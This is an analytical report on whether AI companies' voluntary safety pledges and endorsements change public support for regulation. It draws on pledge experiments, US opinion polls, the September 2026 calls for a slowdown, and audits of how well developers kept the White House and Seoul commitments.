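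Asking people the same question repeatedly may also have prompted them to change their answers. To check this, Malhotra and colleagues recruited about 2,000 new participants for neonics and another 2,000 for tuna in March 2018, through an online marketplace for small jobs. Some gave an opinion only once, either with a pledge or without one. The pledges still reduced support for regulation, and the public again failed to distinguish deep pledges from shallow ones.

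### Pledges that increased support

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found by contrast that announced changes in company practice could increase support for legislation, with effects that depended on people's politics. Their two studies tested whether a company's adoption of a contested practice, such as selling cage-free eggs or sustainable timber, changes support for a law that would make the practice compulsory. They had expected that people might think the private sector was already dealing with the problem, or might realise that the problem needed a law. Kim and colleagues, apparently describing the same research, call the increase moderate and say that it was strongest among conservatives.

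Politics might matter because a conservative who distrusts environmental campaigners may trust a large company. *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* (2021) reports that Ash Gillis and colleagues found private-sector action can increase support for dealing with climate change. It also warns about "tempering concern" over the climate, so news of such action may reassure some people and mobilise others.

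The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the studies asked about different kinds of laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what one company was already doing. If McDonald's can buy cage-free eggs, a law requiring them looks practical, and it would do more good because other companies haven't changed. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the pledge, in an industry where often every company had already signed. Someone might reasonably see the pledge as a model for the first kind of law and a substitute for the second. But the studies also differed in other ways, and nobody has shown that this difference explains the results.

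### Real companies and a failed replication

Kim and colleagues provide the best check on both results because they registered their plans in advance, used real company pledges, and recruited more than 2,800 people to represent the US population.

In their first study, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Some were also told that Coca-Cola supported a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles, some were told that it opposed the bill, and the rest were told nothing about its position. The company had supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others, so the researchers could describe either position without lying. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill.

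The study also found that reading about the pledges to keep plastic out of the sea made people see Coca-Cola as more moral and more credible, but it did not make the company any better at persuading them for or against the bill. An AI developer might likewise improve its image with a safety pledge without making its opinion of a bill more persuasive.

Kim and colleagues designed their second study to make opinions as easy to shift as possible. They returned to neonics, a subject on which few people have firm views and on which Malhotra and colleagues had found strong crowding out. Participants read arguments against regulation and material about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, backed by the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulating neonics rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared different people, and by about 5 when they compared the same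 people before and after. The 3-point rise was about a seventh of a standard deviation, too small to matter much in practice.

The rise may be small because the pledge had two larger, opposing effects that largely cancelled out. People who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and those who thought so were more supportive of regulation. But people who read about Walmart also thought the problem was already on its way to being fixed, and those who thought so were less supportive. These links fit that explanation, but they are only correlations.

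Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of a pledge by the entire neonics industry. They found no effect in the full sample. Among people who passed a manipulation check, which tests whether participants understood the information as intended, support fell by less than 2 points, a drop of borderline statistical significance.

The two teams therefore reached different conclusions about the same insecticides. Kim and colleagues suspected that, with ESG so often in the news, many people already assumed companies were taking voluntary action, so reading about it would change little. That could explain part of the difference, but the effect was tiny even among those who passed the check. Kim and colleagues' experiments are more realistic, while Malhotra and colleagues found crowding out in several groups, on several subjects and in two repeat tests. A single company's pledge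 probably does little to reduce demand for a law. An industry-wide pledge may reduce it, but the size of that effect is still very uncertain.

*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports a related experiment that measured behaviour as well as opinions. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, researchers offered people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. The offer didn't reduce their donations to political causes or their intention to vote for the law, and if anything it slightly increased their support. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. This is evidence against the idea that any private action makes people feel the job is done, but investing your own money is different from hearing a company's promise.

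### When people doubt the promise

Malhotra and colleagues told participants to "suppose" that companies had acted. In the tuna question, for example, they asked what the government should do if companies took the steps "without being required by the government". Participants didn't have to judge whether the fishing fleets would stay out of the protected waters. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a pledge they assume is kept, an assurance that real pledges seldom offer.

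Doubt about whether a pledge will be kept can greatly reduce its effect on support for a law. The voter in the earlier example stopped supporting the law because the pledge would cut the harm from 100 to 50, less than the law's cost of 60. If the voter gives the pledge only a 40% chance of being kept, the expected harm is 80 and the law is still worth having. The pledge changes this voter's mind only if the voter thinks that chance is above 80%.

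*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports a survey experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland, which was holding a referendum on whether to regulate how companies behave in other countries. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Voluntary initiatives by companies reduced that support, but only credible ones reduced it substantially.

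Public distrust of voluntary pledges makes it harder for an industry to avoid a law. It also partly protects the public, because people who doubt a pledge keep asking for a law. The public is worst off when it believes a pledge that companies then break, because it gets neither the voluntary restraint nor the law.

### Pledges by nearly every leading AI developer

Applying these results to AI requires inference. The White House commitments of 2023 and the pledge that six companies made in 2026 are broad if "the industry" means the best-known American developers, but much narrower if it includes the Chinese ones. Participants in the experiments learned exactly what share of companies had joined, whereas someone who reads that "leading AI companies" have made a promise may assume that nearly all of them have. The officials' responses suggest that an opponent of the pledge could weaken its effect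 by naming a single important holdout. This would also be a fair argument about AI, because one developer that ignores a safety rule could do serious harm by itself, while one fishing company in twenty can catch only a limited number of tuna.

The public's indifference to how much a pledge requires gives developers a reason to promise little. A weak pledge is easier to get every company to sign than a demanding one, and if people notice the number of signatures more than the contents, it may also do more to reduce demand for a law. Undecided people are probably the most likely to be swayed this way.

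The kind of law probably matters too. SB 53 required practices that several developers had already promised, so a pledge might help a law like that by making it look feasible, as in Dana and Nadler's studies. A law that lets the government block a dangerous model goes much further than most pledges, and people are more likely to see a pledge as a substitute for it.

The combined evidence suggests that a pledge by almost every leading developer might lower public support for a strict law by zero to about ten points out of a hundred. The lower half of that range seems more likely, given Kim and colleagues' results and the public's preference for government rules over self-regulation by AI companies.

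A pledge could still delay a law without changing public opinion. Druckman and Valdes (2018), in *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, argue that when citizens and activists seek change directly from companies, legislators may have less incentive to respond to what citizens want. The officials whom Malhotra and colleagues surveyed became less favourable to regulation when a whole industry acted, but most were mayors, council members and other local officials, who will have little say over frontier AI. Only 11% of the first group surveyed and 6% of the second worked at the federal level.

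## Surveys of what the public makes of AI companies' safety proposals

The pledge experiments used fishing fleets, carmakers and a soft-drinks company, and people may see AI developers differently. The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about developers directly in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Of these, 43% thought AI companies had designed their proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% couldn't say.

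### The wording and the dates

The question began "AI companies have proposed regulations for the AI industry" and asked which of four statements best reflected the respondent's view. Respondents could answer that the proposals were "primarily designed to benefit the companies", specifically "by shaping regulations in ways that favor established players and block competition", or that they were "primarily designed to protect the public", because the companies were "genuinely trying to prevent harm from AI". They could also answer that the proposals were "equally motivated by public interest and company self-interest", or choose "I'm not sure / I don't have enough information to say".

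The suspicious answer combines general doubt with a particular theory, that big companies use rules to shut out small ones. Respondents who thought developers propose weak rules to head off strong ones, or just want good publicity, had no answer of their own and probably chose this one. The 43% is therefore a better measure of suspicion in general than of agreement with that theory. The question also named no company or proposal, so it didn't measure opinion of specific cases such as Anthropic's support for SB 53.

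Verasight may also have missed some goodwill by allowing only one answer. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, people judged several possible reasons why AI companies encourage the use of AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace workers, but smaller majorities also thought they wanted to advance medicine and make everyday tasks easier. Encouraging people to use AI is different from proposing rules for it, but many people evidently think the companies have both good and bad motives, and Verasight's respondents could express that only by choosing "equally".

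Verasight gives two different date ranges for the survey. The full results and a later summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), give 18–19 June, while the article accompanying the results, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), gives 18–29 June. The longer range is probably an error, because Verasight published that article on 29 June. Either way, the interviews took place well before the companies' best-known calls for restraint, which came in September.

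### The people who could not say

A third of Verasight's sample was undecided on the question about motives. Asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic.

"The situation" was a dispute between Anthropic and the government over a new model. The 56% therefore includes people who had missed the news as well as people who had no view of the two sides. Verasight also asked a more general question about who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. On that question, 35% were undecided, compared with 56% on the first. The government's share was 49%, compared with 30%, and the companies' share was 15%, compared with 14%. Because the questions differ, this doesn't prove that undecided people moved from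 one answer to the other. But it suggests that many people who know nothing about a particular dispute still have a general leaning, and that it seldom favours the companies.

The age groups differ mainly in how many people are undecided, and older people are not much more trusting than the young. On the question about motives, 24% of adults under 30 couldn't say, compared with 38% of those aged 65 and over. In the younger group 53% were suspicious, compared with 39% in the older one. Excluding people who were unsure, 71% of those under 30 were suspicious, compared with about 63% in each age group over 30. At every age, between 8% and 10% thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public.

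The undecided third might not divide like everyone else if they learned more. People who follow AI news have heard about particular companies and disputes, while someone who comes to the subject through a single endorsement will have heard mostly about the endorser. In the laboratory, people with no prior attitude responded most to who was speaking. The undecided are therefore the group whose reaction matters most, and also the group we learn least about from Verasight's question.

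Other surveys do not separate people who have no opinion from people who trust nobody. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most popular answer was "none of the above", ahead of the US government, private firms and several kinds of partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat this answer as giving no opinion. But the list had no "not sure" option, so the answer may have combined people who were undecided with people who firmly rejected every candidate. A developer would have to approach the two groups differently, since undecided people need information, while those who rejected every candidate may already discount whatever they hear.

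People can also distrust AI executives without knowing much about their companies. In a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, about 75% did not trust Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to handle AI responsibly, and about 70% did not trust Sam Altman, as unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) reports. Only 59% of the under-30s in Verasight's survey had heard of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If the two samples are comparable, at least one young American in six distrusts Amodei without having heard of his company's main product. They are presumably reacting to the title "AI chief executive", so Anthropic's record of supporting regulation is unlikely to influence them much.

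### How bad is the industry's reputation?

Many of the laboratory findings came from cigarette makers and an oil company, so it helps to know whether the public views AI companies similarly. Verasight asked whether various industries do more good than harm.

| Industry | More good than harm | About equal | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Drug companies | 35% | 34% | 31% |
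| AI companies | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Oil and gas | 25% | 34% | 40% |
| Social media | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Tobacco | 7% | 19% | 75% |

AI companies have about the same reputation as oil companies and a far better one than tobacco companies. Yoon and colleagues also made Exxon look worse than it was, so the sharp drops they found probably overstate how negatively people would react if a developer praised a safety bill.

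People think less of the industry's leaders than of its companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3% had a lot. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported similar distrust three years earlier, when 82% of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

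### Suspicious of the companies, in favour of the rules

The same people who doubt the companies' motives support measures that some of the companies have asked for. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported requiring independent review of AI companies' most powerful systems before deployment, and 81% would let the government block a system that posed a risk.

These groups must overlap, because only 12% of the sample opposed independent review. Even if all of those opponents suspected the companies' motives, 31% of the sample would be both suspicious and supportive of review, which is nearly three quarters of the suspicious group. By the same arithmetic, at least 64% of the people who couldn't judge the companies' motives supported review.

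This support is probably less settled than the 89% suggests. Verasight offered two answers for the measure and two against, with no "not sure" option. When the AI Policy Institute included that option in the same month, 71% of likely voters supported mandatory safety testing before release, 13% opposed it and the rest were unsure. The institute is an advocacy body with an interest in showing support for regulation, so its results deserve some of the skepticism that people apply to developers, though it does publish its full question wording. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that the 1,007 voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording of the question.

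People may prefer the government to AI companies without trusting the government. In the May CBS News poll, two thirds of Americans thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately.

People who distrust a company have more reason to want somebody else to check its work, so suspicion of AI companies fits easily with support for regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found this pattern in American survey data from 2023, where people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. This is only a correlation, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may both trust its makers and dislike restrictions. But if trust itself reduces the demand for rules, a developer that endorses a law could gain people's trust and make the law seem less necessary to them,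 much as a pledge might reduce support for regulation.

### Why high support does not make endorsements irrelevant

Although people distrust the companies and support the rules anyway, the surveys can't show whether endorsements make a difference, because nobody in them read that a developer had endorsed the measure. In Verasight's questionnaire, the items on independent review came before any mention of the companies' own proposals, so the 89% is an estimate of support without an endorsement. If Verasight had told people that OpenAI wanted independent review, the figure might have stayed at 89% or fallen to 75%.

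Support could not have risen much, because a measure that nine in ten people already back has little support left to gain and plenty to lose. A popular principle is therefore a poor test of whether endorsements persuade people. An endorsement could matter more for a specific bill, with details that most people can't assess. A voter who wants independent review may still wonder, on learning that a developer likes a particular bill, whether its reviewers would really be independent.

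Verasight randomised whether respondents saw the proposer's name in one question, about making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% among the half of the sample told that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64% among the half told that the senator was Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent. That five-point gap is close to the limit of what chance could produce. The drop was larger among Republicans, from 59% to 48%. In the whole sample, strong support and strong opposition were each three points higher with Sanders' name, which hints that it may have pushed some people in each direction.

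Sanders was not an interested party in the sense used here, and Republicans had obvious political reasons to react to his name. Still, the result shows that support for a popular idea can depend on who proposes it. An experiment that replaced Sanders' name with Anthropic's, and the stock transfer with a safety measure, would be almost exactly the one that is missing.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

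The most prominent endorsement of a safety measure by AI developers so far came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

AI company leaders supported Amodei's plan to different extents. The plan had three steps: independent evaluators with permanent, employee-level access to each company, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but did not explicitly commit xAI to admitting evaluators, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026).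 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but wanted to work through the details, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

This endorsement appeared to go against the companies' interests, since a company that slows down risks losing sales and its technical lead. But that risk is much smaller if every leading competitor slows down too, and agreeing with a post on social media requires no sacrifice. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares publicly, and sceptics had sometimes dismissed earlier warnings as a way to advertise how powerful the companies' products were. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that week, insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". An insincere person would be less likely to give up a job at a leading laboratory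 than to write a worried essay, so Coxon's word is arguably better evidence that the fear is real, though not that a slowdown would help.

Some customers took the companies' unanimous calls for a slowdown, which might otherwise have impressed an undecided listener, as a threat to competition. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The Business Times had already pointed out that antitrust enforcers might not allow the companies to coordinate their pace.

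### What polls taken afterwards can show

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Of those polled, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. The poll also found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

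At least 42% of the sample both followed the news and worried that the companies were doing too little, which is about six in ten of those who followed it. They weren't necessarily rejecting the companies' calls, because Amodei himself argued that safety work had fallen behind. Someone who believed his essay would also worry that companies hadn't done enough, so the 73% includes people the calls may have convinced along with people who ignored or disbelieved them.

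The 55% also can't be credited to the companies, because nobody knows what it would have been without them. Americans were already uneasy about the pace of AI before September. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% of Americans in a May Economist/YouGov poll said AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% said so in an AP-NORC poll published in October. The seven-point difference is more likely due to the pollsters' different samples and questions than to the companies' calls backfiring.

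The form of the question makes at least as much difference. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated and 47% wanted them to slow down, a total of 77%. Around the same time, Reuters and Ipsos found 55% in favor of a slowdown.

Using the same pollster and the same question removes that problem, but it doesn't show why opinion changed. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% of people thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The change is within the margin of error. Even if it were real, the companies' calls were only one of many events in those weeks that could have caused it. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* lists cyber incidents involving the companies' models and two resignations from Anthropic. Data centres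 had also become an issue in the election campaign then under way, and the lawsuit over the slowdown came on the second day of the poll.

Comparing people who had followed the news with people who hadn't would not help either, because the two groups differ in many other ways. A survey already under way when the essay appeared on 12 September could have compared people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. That would remove most of the slower changes, though not the effect of Coxon's resignation three days earlier. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll that found Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, could not make this comparison because it began on 16 September, four days after the essay.

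Opinion has hardly changed over a longer period. The University of Maryland found 78% support for letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems, compared with 77% in 2024. In the meantime, developers publicly supported some safety rules and resisted others. Their endorsements may have had no effect on opinion, or other events may have offset their effect.

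### Experiments on AI opinion

Randomised experiments can avoid these problems, and a few have tested what people think of AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to testing a developer's endorsement. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint design, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Each person compared nine pairs of proposed regulations covering AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

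People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They chose proposals written by government only about 3 points more often than proposals written by technology firms. The 3-point gap slightly understates the preference for government, because both proposals had the same kind of author in about 43% of the pairs. Allowing for this, a government proposal would have beaten a technology firms' proposal about 53% of the time, and a safety proposal would have beaten an innovation proposal about 61% of the time.

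On these figures, people care much more about what a regulation is for than who writes it, and would usually choose a safety rule written by technology firms over an innovation rule written by the government. Their preference for government authorship is far weaker than the 62% to 24% that the AI Policy Institute found. The institute asked American voters about that choice alone, while Lundgren and Tallberg made people weigh it against other considerations and averaged the results across seven countries. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authorship, people in Brazil slightly preferred the firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. People also had no clear preference on workplace AI, perhaps because they thought that firms knew the subject best.

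However, developing a regulation differs from endorsing one. A person could reasonably object to companies writing the rules, because they could insert loopholes, but welcome their support for rules that a legislature has written. The experiment also referred to "technology firms" in general, so it can't show what effect naming a particular developer would have.

In another experiment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no message or one about AI's effect on the environment. The message was positive or negative and came from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised people's view of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points, and the negative one lowered it by about 29. The messenger hardly mattered, as the positive message raised people's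 view by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist.

The messages had smaller effects on support for policy. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged about 42 without a message. It rose by 5 points after the negative message and fell by 4 after the positive one, though the fall could be due to chance. The messenger made a statistically detectable difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled refrigerators. One such result is unsurprising with so many comparisons.

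Brodeur and colleagues showed that two sources with nothing to gain from the message were about equally persuasive. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers of both versions had scientific authority to rely on. The result does not show that a developer would have been as persuasive, because people may discount a source that stands to gain.

Campaigners have tested what to say about AI more than who should say it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend emphasizing nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, over human extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups where conservatives and liberals both responded well to a case for safeguards that began with present problems, turned to the Hugging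 Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophes.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment in which a randomly chosen group of participants, but not the rest, learned that an AI developer endorses a safety measure. This is the most important gap in the evidence, and a fairly ordinary survey could fill it.

One group of respondents would read only a short description of a real measure. A second group would also learn that an independent engineer supported it, and a third that a named developer did. Further groups could learn what the measure would cost the developer or how the developer might profit from it. This would test whether people give an endorsement more credit when they can tell that it goes against the developer's interests. Researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by choosing a measure that a developer really has endorsed and mentioning the endorsement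 only to some respondents.

The effect of the companies' endorsement would be easier to measure with a little-known bill that has serious arguments on both sides than with independent review or a slowdown. Independent review in general is already so popular that an endorsement could add little support. A slowdown divides people more evenly, but 69% of Americans had followed news of the companies' calls for one by late September, so much of the control group would already know about the endorsement.

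The survey would also need a "not sure" answer and a separate question about trust in the developer. Asking for opinions a week or two beforehand would identify undecided people without reminding them of their answers during the experiment. A second interview some weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

Sample size is the main practical obstacle. Each group would need about 1,600 people, nearly as many as Verasight's whole sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in support for a measure that half the public supports. If only a third of people are undecided, detecting the same change among them would take about 4,700 people per group, or about 14,000 for three groups. Lundgren and Tallberg recruited that many across seven countries. Screening people first and inviting only those with no view of the measure would be cheaper.

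## Audits of whether AI developers keep their pledges

Surveys can show how much people trust AI companies, but judging how much of that trust is deserved requires comparing what the companies promised with what they did. This is hard because their pledges tend to be vague and most of their safety work happens out of public view.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* compares AI developers' conduct with the promises first made in 2023. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

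### Turning a promise into a score

The White House set out its eight commitments in a three-page document without specifying what a company must do to fulfil them. Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 phrases from the text into a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator.

The third commitment, for example, is to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. This commitment became three indicators:

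- Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment?
- Does it have a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal them?
- Does it restrict access to people who need the weights for their jobs?

Security measures counted as a "yes" only if they specifically protected the model weights. General statements about cloud security did not count, and neither did limits on who could see a company's code or data.

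For evidence, Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and security policies, and ignored leaks and news coverage. They collected documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each decision, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. These are some of the resulting scores for the security of model weights.

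| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Restricted access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

OpenAI had described research environments built to protect its weights and a service that controls access to them, but Wang and colleagues found nothing about insider threats. Anthropic had published an insider-risk programme. Anthropic missed the third point because it mentioned access-management tools in its policy without saying that they applied to the weights. It presumably did restrict access to the weights, since it also described two-party controls for protecting them, so the "no" probably reflects the wording of its policy.

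A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. They would have agreed on about half by guessing at random, so the scores depend a good deal on judgement. OpenAI satisfied one more indicator than Anthropic, a gap too small to mean much.

### What the audit found

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Average scores also varied greatly between commitments.

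| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and government | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

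Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17% for model weights in their summary, with 11 companies scoring zero, but 23% in their detailed results. The difference is due to Palantir, a data-analysis company. They count it among the zeros in the summary but give it all three points in the detailed results because it isn't known to develop frontier models. No other company received all three points.

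The 92% at the top of the table also overstates performance, because half of the companies had no model that produced audio or images and automatically received all four points for making such content identifiable. Without those points, the average across all commitments would be about 50%.

The score for rewarding outsiders, on the other hand, is probably too low. The companies promised either to set up bounties for people who find flaws or to add AI systems to their existing bounty programmes. The scoring gives one point for each, so companies that did only one, as Google and Meta did, got 50% for a promise they had arguably kept in full. If either action had earned full marks, the average would have been 50% instead of 34%.

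The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the audit. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's ordinary business better. That seems right, because the first group included most of the companies building the most powerful models, while some of the promises made little sense for companies in the second group such as Salesforce and Palantir. The gap is therefore poor evidence that early signatories were more sincere.

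Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for other companies. Companies earn credit on two of the indicators largely by belonging to the forum. Without those two, the gap falls only from 34 points to 30, so the members had published more about the practices they promised.

### Scoring what companies publish

A "no" in this audit means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for them because it hadn't said whether they covered the risks named in the commitment. OpenAI scored zero for empowering its trust and safety team because Wang and colleagues found no relevant mention of one. Scores therefore depend on how thoroughly a company publishes what it does, and a company that acts without disclosing it will score badly.

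Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments is about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything. They argue that it is still fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises in public and have said they favour transparency. Relying on companies' own documents also gives each company control over its score. Wang and colleagues accept that revealing too much about security could weaken it, but point out that at least one company met each security indicator, which suggests that the others could disclose more without harm.

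This reply is more convincing for some indicators than for others. A bounty programme works only if outsiders know about it, so a company with no visible programme probably doesn't have one, and a zero for bounties is fairly good evidence of a broken promise. An insider-threat programme, however, can work in secret, and a company may prefer that its staff know little about it. Most of the zeros for weight security therefore mean only that the public can't tell whether the company kept its promise.

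Points can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any sufficient step in the promised direction, even if the company was doing the opposite elsewhere. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. What a company publishes about its models may also be wrong. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), independent tests do not always confirm what developers report, and the leading laboratories are disclosing less.

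In 2024, a year after the first companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven what they had done to keep their pledges, and six replied. Their answers showed much the same pattern, with more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing. But the replies were short, and companies' own accounts are what an audit is supposed to check. Meta, for instance, has claimed to fulfil the promise to share information by publishing details of its models. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for that because they read the promise as requiring it to share something that wasn't already public.

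### Credit for what companies did anyway

Even a perfect record of keeping a pledge wouldn't show that the pledge had changed a company's conduct. Salesforce earned its point on protecting children for its role in a technology task force, but the evidence cited dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. The AI search tool looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, several months before the first companies signed. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, but as Wang and colleagues observe, a company that wants customers will do that without a pledge.

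The researchers don't claim to have measured the pledge's effect. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did to meet it and whether they would have done the same without it. Companies have a stake in the answer to that last question, so their answers would need checking too.

Someone deciding whether to believe OpenAI's next promise can learn something from the 83% score, since a company that keeps its promises is more reliable than one that doesn't, whatever its reasons. But a legislator who wants to know whether pledges make AI safer can learn very little from it, because companies that promised only what they were already doing could score 100% without becoming any safer.

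### Letter grades from a panel

Other auditors ask experts for an overall judgement. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They relied on public material and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Five of the nine companies answered it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The questionnaire lets companies describe unpublished work, but a company that doesn't answer may again lose credit for things it does.

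The index also helps in judging the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments center on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it will manage severe risks. Safety frameworks are one of the six areas the index grades, though it doesn't check the Seoul commitments one by one. The table shows the safety framework grades beside the overall grades and the White House scores.

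| Company | White House score | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google | 77% | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- | D- | Yes, as Zhipu |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F | No |
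| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F | Yes |

The seven Seoul signatories received grades from B- to F for their frameworks, so a signature alone did not show whether a company's framework was among the best in the industry or a failure. The four companies with the best frameworks had all signed, but so had Mistral, which did no better than DeepSeek, a non-signatory. Mistral's F does not prove that it broke its pledge, because the experts were judging the quality of the frameworks, and a company can fulfill a pledge with a poor framework.

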